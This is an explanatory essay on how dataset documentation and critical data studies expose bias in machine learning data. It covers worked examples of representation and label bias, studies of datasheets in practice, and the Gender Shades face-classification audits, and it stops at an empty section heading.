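# Dataset documentation and critical data studies as ways of exposing bias in machine learning data

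## How datasets carry bias and how they are examined

In machine learning, a program works out its rules from a collection of examples, called a dataset. What it learns depends on which examples people collected and how they described them, so a dataset that has few examples of some groups, or describes them unfairly, tends to produce a system that serves those groups worse. The resulting differences between groups in how accurately or how well the system treats them are called downstream unfairness. Average figures often hide these differences. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a system can be highly accurate overall while discriminating against particular groups.

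Two traditions look in the data for the causes of bias. Dataset documentation is a written or machine-readable record of how a dataset was made, what it contains and what it should be used for. Its best-known form is the datasheet, which answers a standard set of questions about one dataset. Critical data studies is a branch of social research that treats data as the product of people, institutions and power, and studies how that data came to exist.

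### An invented dataset, from collection to model

Suppose a college that trains electricians has more applicants than places and wants software to predict who is ready for the course. Staff pull the files of 1,000 past applicants. Each applicant sat an entrance test and then spent a trial week in the workshop, after which an instructor marked them "ready" or "not ready".

*A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (Ciston, 2025) gives the usual names for the parts of a dataset. Each applicant is an instance, often a row in a table. The test score and the postcode are features, the columns. The instructor's mark is the label, the answer the program should learn to give. The instructors assign the labels, so they are the annotators, although they never thought of themselves that way.

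The files that the program learns from are its training data. The program adjusts its rule until its answers match the labels as often as possible, and the saved result is the model. Staff then test the model on files they held back. If other colleges start using those files to compare their own software, the files become a benchmark, a dataset for testing and comparing models.

Researchers often call labels the "ground truth". In *Data and its (dis)contents*, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021) prefer "target labels", because a label is what the model has to reproduce, whether or not it matches reality.

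### Representation bias, label bias and proxies

Of a college's 1,000 past applicants, 900 grew up in the city and 100 were recent immigrants. Next year the college expects 600 applicants who grew up in the city and 400 recent immigrants. This mismatch between the people in a dataset and the people a system will be used on is called representation bias.

Whether it does harm depends on the details. Suppose half of each group is ready, and for now the instructors judge everyone correctly. All the ready locals scored 60 or more, and another 180 locals, none of them ready, scored in the fifties. The newcomers took the test in a second language, which lowered their scores by about ten points. Of their 50 ready applicants, 30 scored 60 or more and 20 scored in the fifties, while no unready newcomer reached 50. A program looking for a single cutoff will choose 60, because that misjudges 20 newcomers,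 while a cutoff of 50 would misjudge 180 locals. The model then judges about 98% of the files correctly, but it misses 40% of the ready newcomers and none of the ready locals. Next year it will turn away 80 ready applicants, all of them newcomers.

More data can fix this. Suppose the program sets a separate rule for a group only when it has at least 150 records from that group, to avoid mistaking chance for a pattern. It can't set a rule for newcomers with only 100 of their records, but with 400 it sets their cutoff at 50 and the errors disappear.

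Label bias is systematic error in the recorded answers that gives some groups less accurate or less favourable labels. The college might now have files on 600 locals and 400 newcomers, and have translated the test so that 60 means the same for everyone. All 300 ready locals and all 200 ready newcomers score at least 60, and nobody else does. But the instructors marked 120 of those 200 newcomers "not ready", perhaps because they took hesitant speech for poor workmanship. "Not ready" is therefore the more common label among high-scoring newcomers, so the program learns to predict it for all of them. The program matches the instructors' marks 92% of the time, but it is right about who could actually do the work only 80% of the time, and all 200 errors are ready newcomers. Doubling the number of newcomers in the file would not fix this if the same instructors marked them.

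Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, make the same contrast with two imaginary engineers. One has a smile detector that fails more often on women, and she fixes it by collecting more pictures of women. The other has a hiring model trained on human ratings of candidates. He also collects more women's records, but his model still rates women lower.

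A proxy is a variable that stands in for another. The instructor's mark is a proxy for readiness, much as arrest is a proxy for crime, and Suresh and Guttag note that heavier policing of minority communities changes how crime translates into arrests there. A feature can also be a proxy for a group. Suppose the college tries to correct for the biased marks by deleting the column that identifies newcomers. This would work if nothing else in the file identified them, because 380 of the 500 high scorers carry a "ready" mark and the program would accept them all. But the file still contains postcodes, and 180 of the high-scoring newcomers live in a district called Riverside, along with only 20 high-scoring locals. If the bad marks fall evenly among newcomers, only 92 of those 200 people carry a "ready" mark. Since that is under half, the program learns to reject people from Riverside. It turns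 away 180 of the 200 ready newcomers and the 20 locals who live there.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured these effects by deliberately introducing bias into real datasets. They removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data, or flipped some of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and left the test data unchanged. Their main measure was the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's. A group's true positive rate is the share of its members deserving a favourable answer who receive one from the model.

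| Dataset and groups | No damage | Group removed entirely | 20% of favourable labels flipped | All favourable labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, income (men, women) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| NIH, chest X-rays (men, women) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin conditions (light, dark skin) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Folktables, employment (white, other) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
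| COMPAS, reoffending (white, Black) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

In Adult, removing 80% of the women moved the gap only from 0.08 to 0.09, and removing all of them did about as much harm as flipping a fifth of their favourable labels. Across datasets, label bias did more damage where the proxies were stronger, which is the Riverside effect in real data. Ceccon and colleagues measured proxy strength by training a second model to guess the group from the other features, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 a perfect score. The model scored 0.93 for Adult by gender and above 0.99 for the X-rays, where label bias did great damage, and 0.68 for Folktables and 0.69 for COMPAS, where it did little.

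Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the field has overemphasised underrepresentation. That seems right for these datasets, with two reservations. First, their "unbiased" test sets are random samples of the original data, so any label bias in that data also affects the evaluation. Second, a group's absence can do a lot of harm when the same features predict different outcomes for different groups, as with the newcomers' test scores. Suresh and Guttag cite a study of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs taken mostly in North America and Western Europe. A model trained on it did worse on categories such as "bridegroom" when the pictures came from Pakistan or India.

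Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that, once labels are even mildly biased, a group may do better if developers leave it out of the training data. The evidence for this is weaker. The gap shrank in six of eight comparisons, but only one of those reductions was larger than the spread between repeated runs.

Each of these faults needs a different repair, but an accuracy figure is not enough to distinguish them. To do that, one can ask where the data came from, who is represented, and how the labels were produced. The college's data came from people who could afford a week without wages, so anyone who could not is missing. At first, the data included one newcomer for every nine locals. Instructors assigned the labels after a week, without a second opinion.

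### What critical data studies adds

The three questions have a longer history outside computer science. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) studied classification systems, from lists of diseases to race classification under apartheid, and asked who makes categories and who may change them. They wrote that "each standard and each category valorizes some point of view and silences another." They thought this was inescapable and not bad in itself, but still an ethical choice. In one of their examples, the US immigration service decided that some races and classes of people were desirable residents, which led to quotas favouring affluent Northern and Western Europeans.

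boyd and Crawford (2012), in *Critical Questions for Big Data*, took up the claim that very large datasets let the numbers speak for themselves. Their main example was Twitter, then a favourite source for researchers. Twitter users are not a sample of humanity, some accounts belong to several people or to nobody, and most researchers saw only a fraction of the public messages without knowing how the company had picked it. Millions of records do not cure any of this. They also argued that "cleaning" data, deciding which attributes to count and which to ignore, is already interpretation, and that companies' control over access shapes which questions anyone gets to ask.

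Critical data studies got its name in 2014, when the geographers Dalton and Thatcher published *What does a critical data studies look like* in *Society and Space*. They wanted researchers to ask of any data: "Whose data? On what terms? To what ends?" In the same year, Kitchin and Lauriault (2014) proposed in *Towards critical data studies* that the field study the "data assemblage", meaning everything that shapes a body of data, including the money, laws, habits of thought, equipment and staff behind it. For a census, this includes the stakeholders who negotiate the questions and the fights over its cost. They also borrowed the philosopher Ian Hacking's idea of a looping effect, in which people come to see themselves in the categories an institution has put them in, so that the classification helps to produce what it describes. Later, the research project Knowing Machines (2022) compiled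 a reading list that extended this work to the datasets behind machine learning.

A statistical account like the one above compares the data with a more accurate standard, either the real mix of applicants or their true readiness. Scholars in critical data studies ask where that standard comes from. Somebody decided to class applicants as "ready" or "not ready", to judge this by a week in a workshop, and to sort applicants rather than add places. The college could carry out all of these decisions without error and still favour some people over others. Dalton and Thatcher complained that critics who judge big data only by how well it predicts have already accepted its terms. Some later scholars in the field argue that the word "bias" itself hides questions of power.

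The two accounts differ less than this suggests. Suresh and Guttag, who are computer scientists, count "historical bias" among their types of bias, and it remains even when sampling and measurement are perfect. For example, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, and statistics cannot determine whether an image search for "CEO" should match that share. The critical view has also entered machine learning research. In *Position*, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue that people and technologies construct every ground truth, and that researchers should report the choices involved.

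The founding texts are weaker as evidence. They are programmes and provocations that argue from examples, and they do not measure how much a given category or collector changes a given result. The claim that "all data are made" does not imply that all datasets are equally bad, and boyd and Crawford make the same point about interpretations, so someone still has to examine particular datasets.

### What the 2021 survey found

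Paullada and colleagues reviewed studies of datasets, mostly of images and text. Some of the problems they report are the kinds of bias already described, such as too few darker-skinned faces in facial analysis datasets and too few female pronouns in a standard English language dataset. Other problems affect what a benchmark score means. Models that appeared to detect pneumonia had relied on marks that particular hospitals leave on their X-rays. Language models had done well on reasoning tests even after researchers removed the part of the question that should have contained the answer.

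Some datasets were built for tasks that made no sense. The organisers of a 2020 competition asked entrants to use short samples of students' writing to reproduce a ranking of the students by IQ scores and grades. A model that supposedly detected sexual orientation from faces relied instead on grooming and self-presentation in dating photographs. More data or better sampling would not fix such datasets.

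The survey most strongly criticizes how people make and describe datasets. Developers took whatever data they could get, treated annotation as unskilled work although it requires interpretation, and often left out how they had assigned categories such as race and gender. Even when one team rebuilt ImageNet by following its published method, the new dataset had different statistical properties, largely because the two versions required different levels of agreement between annotators before accepting a label. Paullada and colleagues concluded that repairing datasets one at a time would never end, and that the field had to change what it rewards.

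Their review covers published criticism, so it shows that these faults occur in prominent datasets but not how common they are. More recent work gives little sign that the faults have disappeared. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites studies that found documentation inconsistent and incomplete, with too few organisational incentives for it. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) argues that datasheets describe datasets without judging their quality, and that many authors document their annotators only superficially. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) reports that even benchmarks built to detect bias have gaps in whom they represent.

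### From a record to a fairer outcome

Suppose the documentation is good. For it to make anyone's treatment fairer, five things have to happen, here with the college's first dataset:

1. Someone records the problem. Staff write down that only 100 of the 1,000 files belong to newcomers.
2. Someone reads the record. A developer opens the document before training the model.
3. The reader acts on it. The developer asks for 300 more newcomers' files.
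4. The model changes. Newcomers get a cutoff of 50.
5. Outcomes for people improve. Ready newcomers who would have missed out get places.

Evidence that one step happens does not show that the next one follows. A count of datasets with datasheets measures how much people record, but not whether anyone reads it. An experiment may find that developers notice more problems when they have a datasheet, but that does not show what they would do at work under a deadline. The losses also compound. If each step followed from the previous one 70% of the time, a recorded problem would lead to a better outcome about 24% of the time, and a problem nobody had yet recorded would do so about 17% of the time.

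Thorough documentation can still miss a problem in a dataset. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined a collection of extreme speech from four countries, whose documentation it calls otherwise exemplary. For the Kenyan part, agreement between annotators was only 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The documentation covered the collection as a whole, so readers had no reason to suspect the Kenyan labels.

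Researchers also miss or ignore warnings about datasets. DukeMTMC, a Duke University dataset of surveillance footage of people on its campus who had not consented, was taken down in June 2019, but researchers kept downloading copies and publishing work that used them. Paullada and colleagues argue that a central register of withdrawn datasets would not be enough, because researchers would also need training and a reason to consult it.

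Efforts to correct bias can fail, as when an engineer collected more women's records for a hiring model but the ratings themselves were biased. A model can also improve without helping anyone if people use it for a purpose other than the one it was built for. Suresh and Guttag describe risk scores that were built to predict reoffending but that courts have also used to help decide the length of sentences.

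A person filling in a datasheet may notice a gap and fix it before release. Ciston quotes the inventors of the datasheet, who wanted it to "encourage reflection" among the people making datasets as well as to inform the people choosing them. A finished datasheet does not show what its author changed while writing it, so a researcher would have to watch dataset makers at work to find out whether this reflection happens.

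## What datasheets ask, and a test with 23 engineers

The datasheet takes its name from the electronics industry. Every capacitor comes with a sheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, so an engineer can judge whether it suits a circuit. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* that every dataset should come with a datasheet too. They revised the datasheet's questions over about two years, with comments from researchers, lawyers and product teams at two large American technology companies, and published the final version in 2021.

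The analogy shows why small facts about data are worth recording. A slight flaw that is harmless in a capacitor on its own can be serious in a particular machine. Similarly, the college's shortage of newcomers' files mattered more when more newcomers applied.

The analogy is weaker for testing. Electronics manufacturers follow international standards that specify how to make and test a component. Gebru and colleagues proposed no such tests for datasets. A datasheet contains what its author knows and chooses to write, and the January 2020 version of their paper states that they do not intend a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains.

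### The seven groups of questions

The questions are arranged in groups that follow the stages of a dataset's life. The table paraphrases a few from each group and answers them for the college that trains electricians.

| Group | Some of the questions | The college's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did someone create the dataset, and who paid? | To choose among applicants for a course with too few places |
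| Composition | What is each instance? Is the sample representative? Which subpopulations does it identify? | 1,000 past applicants, 100 of them newcomers |
| Collection | How did the creators get the data? Who did the work, and for what pay? Did people consent? | From an entrance test and an unpaid trial week |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What did the creators change or label? Did they keep the raw data? | Instructors marked each applicant "ready" or "not ready" |
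| Uses | Could anything about the data lead to unfair treatment? What should nobody use it for? | Not for colleges with a different mix of applicants |
| Distribution | Who can get the dataset, and on what terms? | Other colleges, on request |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors, and how will users hear of it? | The admissions office, by email |

Gebru and colleagues recommend that dataset creators read the questions before collecting any data, while plans can still change. They also oppose automating the answers, because they want writing them to make people think.

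Many of the questions could be answered with a yes or no, but they also request a description. If a creator wrote only "yes" when asked whether a sample was representative, readers could not check that judgment, so the question also asks how the creator verified it. Gebru and colleagues adopted this wording after watching product teams use earlier drafts, and they warn against treating the questions as a checklist.

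The trials led to two other changes. Product teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so Gebru and colleagues spread them through the other sections. On advice from lawyers, they also replaced questions about compliance with questions about facts. For example, an engineer now reports whether people consented to the collection of their data, without having to judge whether the collection was lawful.

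The questions cover representation better than labels. Creators have to describe any labelling they did, but no question specifically covers the annotators' backgrounds or how often they disagreed. The college could answer every question honestly without revealing that its instructors' marks were biased. The gap is significant because label bias did more damage than underrepresentation in most of the experiments by Ceccon and colleagues.

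### A datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild

To try out their questions, Gebru and colleagues wrote a datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people. Researchers, most of them at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, released the collection in 2007 to test whether software can tell if two photographs show the same person. Gebru and colleagues had not made the dataset, so they worked from its website and published papers. They included the datasheet in the 2020 version of their paper but not in the final one.

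The most revealing answer covers subpopulations. It lists 77.5% of the people as male and 22.5% as female, 83.5% as white, 8.5% as Black and 8% as Asian, and under 2% as aged 20 or younger. The creators had not published these figures with the dataset, and users had no such breakdown for seven years, until two other researchers, Hu Han and Anil Jain, produced one for a 2014 paper. Han and Jain had three paid online workers judge each photograph, so the figures describe how people looked to strangers.

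The answers about collection help explain the imbalance. The photographs came from online news, so the dataset reflects whom journalists chose to picture. A face-detection program then searched each photograph, and the creators kept only the faces it found. According to the datasheet, this program may make systematic errors by race, gender or age. If it missed one group's faces more often, it excluded more of that group before anyone could count them. The creators also removed anyone they could not name from the caption.

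Other answers are less useful. Gebru and colleagues answered the question about whether the sample is representative by saying only that the dataset does not contain all possible instances. When answering whether anything about the data could lead to unfair treatment, they wrote that there was "minimal risk for harm" because the photographs were already public, which is a point about privacy. A developer who read only that answer would be reassured, but in the next one they advise against high-stakes uses such as law enforcement, and in a box for other comments at the end they mention that most of the people are male and white.

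The datasheet records no consent from the people pictured and lists ethical review as "unknown". Even "unknown" is more than most datasets offer, since *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found almost no information about ethical review on sharing platforms.

Even this carefully written datasheet has mistakes and gaps. It gives the number of people as 5,749 in one place and 5,649 in another. It also lists race and gender separately, so a reader cannot tell how many Black women the dataset contains. If race and gender were unrelated, there would be about 110. Testing whether software can recognise someone across photographs requires at least two photographs of that person, and only 29% of the people in the dataset have more than one. At that rate, a test on Black women would rely on about 30 individuals.

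### What the rival formats reveal

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets in 2018. Reid and Williams (2023) summarise them in *Right the Docs* as describing the speakers, the annotators and the setting in which people spoke or wrote. Of these formats, the data statement shows most directly who assigned the labels. If the college disclosed that all its instructors were native speakers of the local language, a reader might wonder how they had judged applicants who spoke it hesitantly. But creators usually write one statement for a whole collection, which is how the unreliable Kenyan labels in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* escaped notice.

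Sarah Holland and colleagues modelled their Dataset Nutrition Label, also from 2018, on food labels. It presents a dataset's "ingredients" compactly, with charts of the data and notes on anything unusual. The charts can reveal patterns that the creators never noticed and so could not have written down. For example, a chart of marks by postcode might have shown the college that something was wrong in Riverside. However, *Symphony* (2022) points out that the charts show totals but no samples of the data. They would probably not reveal that a model could use hospital marks on X-rays to predict pneumonia, because readers would need to see the X-rays to notice the marks. A second version of the label added alerts about licences and possible harms.

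Mahima Pushkarna and colleagues at Google took nearly the opposite approach in their 2022 Data Cards, which concentrated on information that nobody could work out from the data itself. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) describes the cards as covering a dataset's whole life cycle. For the college, a card might explain why it chose a one-week trial and what other tests it had considered. No chart would show that, and a datasheet's author could easily leave it out.

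The formats overlap a good deal, and the second nutrition label includes questions taken from datasheets. None of them would prove that the instructors' marks were wrong. To prove that, the college would need a second opinion on the same applicants or a record of how the rejected ones did elsewhere.

*Datasheets for Healthcare AI* (2025) addresses further gaps in the datasheet by adding fields for types of bias, risk assessment and regulation. The paper reports that no suitable dataset could be found to try it on, because most lacked even the basic information covered by existing formats.

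### Boyd's experiment

As part of a doctorate at the University of Maryland, Boyd tested in July 2020 whether a datasheet helps engineers notice ethical problems in data (*Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*).

Boyd recruited 23 people who worked with machine learning data, eight of them students, and gave them an invented assignment. A chain of jewellery shops wanted software that would detect faces in its shops, and later recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. Everyone received this brief and a deliberately unbalanced set of 171 photographs of faces. Judging by appearance, 71% of the photographs showed men and 24% women, while 89% showed white people and 5% people who were not white.

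Boyd randomly chose 11 of the engineers to receive a datasheet as well. It stated that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly male and white, and that the people pictured had not necessarily consented. The engineers had about 25 minutes to decide whether and how to use the data, and they thought aloud as they worked. Boyd then interviewed them, beginning with general questions about their plans and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues.

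| When the engineer first raised an ethical issue | With datasheet (11) | Without datasheet (12) |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

That is 64% against 33% unprompted, but chance could easily produce a difference this large among so few engineers. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, measures how likely that is. It assumes the datasheet made no difference, so the same 11 people would have spoken up whoever received it. There are 1,352,078 ways to choose which 11 of the 23 engineers get a datasheet. In 203,413 of them, or 15%, at least seven datasheets go to people who would have spoken up anyway. A two-sided test also counts results in the opposite direction that are at least as unlikely, which here means three datasheets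 or fewer going to those people. These add 94,513 ways, or 7%, for a p-value of about 0.22.

If datasheets had no effect, a result at least this unlikely would still occur more than one time in five, and researchers usually want less than one in 20. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points against the datasheet to about 59 in its favour, so the data fit a large benefit, a small one or none. If the true rates were 64% and 33%, a study would need nearly 50 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Boyd's experiment is a good reason to run that study, but it does not establish the effect. Later papers sometimes cite it too confidently. Reid and Williams, for example, write that Boyd "demonstrates" the benefit of datasheets.

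The result for biased training data is weaker still. Five engineers with a datasheet raised the problem while working, compared with four without one, and the same test gives a p-value of about 0.68. This is disappointing because the datasheet practically stated that the data was unbalanced. With the interviews included, the counts in Boyd's table add up to 17 people who mentioned biased data at some point, but the text gives 15, and Boyd does not explain the discrepancy.

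### What the engineers did with the datasheet

Ten of the 11 engineers opened the datasheet without encouragement, although three of them first remarked on its length and put it aside for a while. The one who never read it was also the only person in the study who raised no ethical issue, even when Boyd asked directly. Someone with little interest in ethics may also be less likely to open a datasheet, so the difference may not be due to reading it.

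Of the seven engineers who raised an issue unprompted, four did so while reading the datasheet. Two of these four raised consent and two raised bias. The other three engineers were looking at the brief or the photographs, which both groups had.

The clearest case of a datasheet changing someone's mind is that of an engineer whom Boyd calls P11DS. The engineer described face detection as "scary" within the first minute, but then joked through much of the datasheet, repeatedly saying "don't care" about confidentiality and whether anyone could identify the people pictured. The engineer then reached the question of whether anyone had analysed the dataset's impact on those people. The answer was no. Neither the question nor the answer mentioned a particular harm, but learning that nobody had checked was enough that the engineer began to feel uncomfortable and said, "I'm starting to think other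 thoughts here beyond the immediate task at hand."

One engineer who had no datasheet brought up *Coded Bias*, a project about bias in facial recognition, before opening the photographs. The engineer then judged the set "almost uniformly distributed", although about nine in ten faces appeared white. Someone can know about a kind of bias and still miss it in the data at hand, and documentation with a simple count might have prevented that here.

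Some of the measured effect may come from the method. People reading a document aloud tend to comment on what is in it, so engineers whose datasheet mentioned consent had an extra reason to talk about consent. Boyd acknowledges that both groups may have noticed problems equally often, and that the datasheet may only have made them seem worth mentioning. The interviews fit this explanation, since every engineer without a datasheet named at least one issue by the end. Seven people across the two groups first did so when Boyd asked, which suggests that a direct question from a colleague could be an easy alternative to a datasheet.

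Boyd also watched the engineers' screens while coding the recordings, and so could see who had a datasheet. Boyd writes in the dissertation's summary that datasheet readers noticed issues "earlier", but found the exact moment of recognition too uncertain to compare times. The sample had no Black participants, and the sessions took place during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were thinking about race and policing.

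Four engineers, all of whom had a datasheet, said only that they might replace the dataset. One engineer without a datasheet planned to darken the skin in existing photographs. A datasheet can report the proportions in a dataset, but someone still has to decide which proportions are right, and the engineers disagreed. Some wanted equal numbers from each group, others wanted to match the shops' customers or the US population, and one wanted to match the population of criminals.

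### Later studies of writers and readers

Boyd studied people who read a datasheet that someone else had written. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues studied the people who have to write datasheets. They interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company, had them answer 51 datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently worked with, and interviewed them again.

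The practitioners thought documentation was useful, mainly for finding datasets and helping new colleagues. But they did not connect the questions with fairness or other ethical concerns, even though several are about demographic groups and consent. They cared more about whether they had permission to use a dataset than about whether they should use it. Many of the scientists thought the best documentation for a dataset was the code that produces it.

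This is evidence against the hope that filling in a datasheet makes people reflect, and two of the datasheet's inventors, Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, were among those who reported it. But as Heger and colleagues acknowledge, it was not a fair trial of datasheets. They left out the advice on when to answer each question, and the practitioners were describing data that already existed, so they could not change how it was collected. Ten of the 14 also chose datasets that grow continuously, although datasheets are meant for ones that rarely change.

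The practitioners wanted software to fill in as much as possible, but Gebru and colleagues refused to automate the answers. Software could count the newcomers in the college's files and keep the figure up to date, and busy people are more likely to produce documentation if it takes little effort. But software could not detect that some people had never applied because they could not afford a week without wages. A sensible compromise would be to automate the counts and leave the questions about reasons and missing people to the dataset's creators. Heger and colleagues similarly recommend combining automation with more explicit prompts to reflect.

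Readers of dataset documentation have trouble too. Reid and Williams interviewed 13 people who work with voice data or similar recordings and examined the documentation for nine voice datasets. The documents described speakers so differently that practitioners could not easily compare them. One interviewee needed to know the balance of men and women to train and test a speech system, but sometimes could not find it. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites interviews with 45 practitioners which found the documentation of public datasets is "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data". Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, interviewed another 24 and concluded that organisations need to decide why they are documenting as well as what to record and how.

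Two studies tested related tools. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) reports an experiment with 29 practitioners who gave responsible AI a low priority. They looked for possible harms from AI systems under three conditions: without help, with ordinary stories about harm, and with stories designed to be memorable. Such people rarely volunteer for research on ethics, so studies that rely on volunteers may make documentation look more effective than it would be in an ordinary workplace. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) describes a pilot in which 23 volunteers assessed a new format for documenting models. The pilot measured how easily they could use the format, compare models and keep the information current.

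These studies examined what people wrote, noticed or said they would do, but none measured the fairness of a finished model. To measure how datasheets affect fairness, researchers could give many teams the same data, give only some of them a datasheet, and compare how often the resulting models fail for different groups of people.

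## Who appears in face datasets

An audit measures a finished dataset or system, often without help from its makers. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited three companies' software for guessing from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. Gebru also led the work on datasheets. Buolamwini's reason for the study was personal, as she recalls on the MIT Media Lab's project page that software failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask.

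### Two benchmarks and 1,270 parliamentarians

Buolamwini and Gebru first checked who was in two existing benchmarks. IJB-A, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in 2015, covered 500 public figures, and its creators had tried to make it geographically diverse. Adience, from 2014, covered 2,284 people. One of the two researchers sorted the faces by the Fitzpatrick scale, six skin types that dermatologists use to judge skin cancer risk. The pair called the first three types lighter and the last three darker. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience.

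"Gender Shades" classifies faces by skin type rather than race because people in one racial category can look very different, and because racial categories vary between countries. But the Fitzpatrick scale it uses is skewed toward lighter skin, since three of its six types can describe people usually seen as white.

For a more balanced test, Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. Most of the darker-skinned people came from Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa, and most of the lighter-skinned people came from Iceland, Finland and Sweden. All six countries ranked high for the share of women in parliament. A dermatologist made the final decision on skin type, while the researchers judged gender from names, titles and appearance. Governments had posted the portraits under permissive licences, and the study did not address consent.

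In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. The table gives each group's share of the three benchmarks, followed by how often each product misclassified the gender of people in that group.

| Group | Share of IJB-A | Share of Adience | Share of parliamentarians | Microsoft errors | Face++ errors | IBM errors |
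|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 4.4% | 7.4% | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 16.0% | 6.4% | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 20.2% | 44.6% | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 59.4% | 41.6% | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. Looking only at gender or only at skin type would have understated the problem. IBM's product, for example, misclassified 20.3% of women and 22.4% of darker-skinned people, but 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

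### How an average hides a small group

A product's overall error rate is the sum of each group's error rate multiplied by its share of the benchmark. For IBM, the parliamentarians give:

0.213 × 34.7% + 0.250 × 12.0% + 0.233 × 7.1% + 0.303 × 0.3% = 12.1%

If the product made errors at the same rates on the people in IJB-A, the result would be:

0.044 × 34.7% + 0.160 × 12.0% + 0.202 × 7.1% + 0.594 × 0.3% = 5.1%

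The product's error rate for darker-skinned women is the same in both cases, but its overall error rate is less than half as high on IJB-A. A product that misclassified every darker-skinned woman and no one else would have an even lower overall error rate on IJB-A, 4.4%.

Reporting each group separately would help, but IJB-A has only 22 darker-skinned women. If a product got eight of them wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its true error rate would run from about 17% to 59%. The parliamentarians include about 270 darker-skinned women, so the interval for IBM's product is narrower, from 29% to 41%.

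Picture quality is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses, which might have caused some of the errors, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the parliament included people with both lighter and darker skin. Microsoft's product got 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there wrong and made no errors on anyone else.

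The audit could not show why the products made more errors on darker-skinned women, because none of the companies had disclosed its training data. A plausible cause is that the data included too few darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru also suggest that it had too few examples of certain face shapes or ways of presenting gender, which may be more common among people with darker skin. Their own benchmark includes no Asian or American parliaments, and its official portraits of politicians are easier to classify than most everyday photographs.

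### What changed after the audit

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) reported a second test, from August 2018. It covered new versions of the three products and added two companies not named in the first audit, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos.

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same group, 2018 | Errors on everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
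| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |

The named companies improved a great deal in little over a year without making their products worse for lighter-skinned men. It is unclear how much of this improvement was due to the audit. Amazon and Kairos are a weak control group because nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may have improved just as quickly from a worse start. The companies also differed in size, customers and technology. Kairos had responded publicly to the first audit, so it knew about the problem without having been named.

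IBM's reply to the researchers, which MIT Media Lab published, weakens the case further. IBM wrote that it had already spent nine months on a new version with different training data. The researchers sent their results in December 2017, so IBM must have started well before it saw them.

Some evidence suggests that the audit mattered. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned it when they announced their new versions, and the largest gains were for darker-skinned women. The pattern of gains is weaker evidence than it looks, because Microsoft had no errors on lighter-skinned men to fix. Public exposure probably made the work more urgent and influenced which errors the companies fixed first, but they might have made many of the same improvements anyway. A better study would test many companies privately, publish the results for a random half and then test them all again.

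IBM and Microsoft stressed the importance of data, but outsiders could not tell which faces they had added or whether they had also changed their algorithms. The companies might have tuned their products to official portraits. The researchers had not shared their benchmark, but their paper contained enough information to rebuild it, and IBM tested the new version of its software on a replica. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, far below the 17.0% in the second audit, because it counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%.

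Progress in classifying gender does not imply progress in recognising people. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms, including their ability to tell whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

### Diversity without consent

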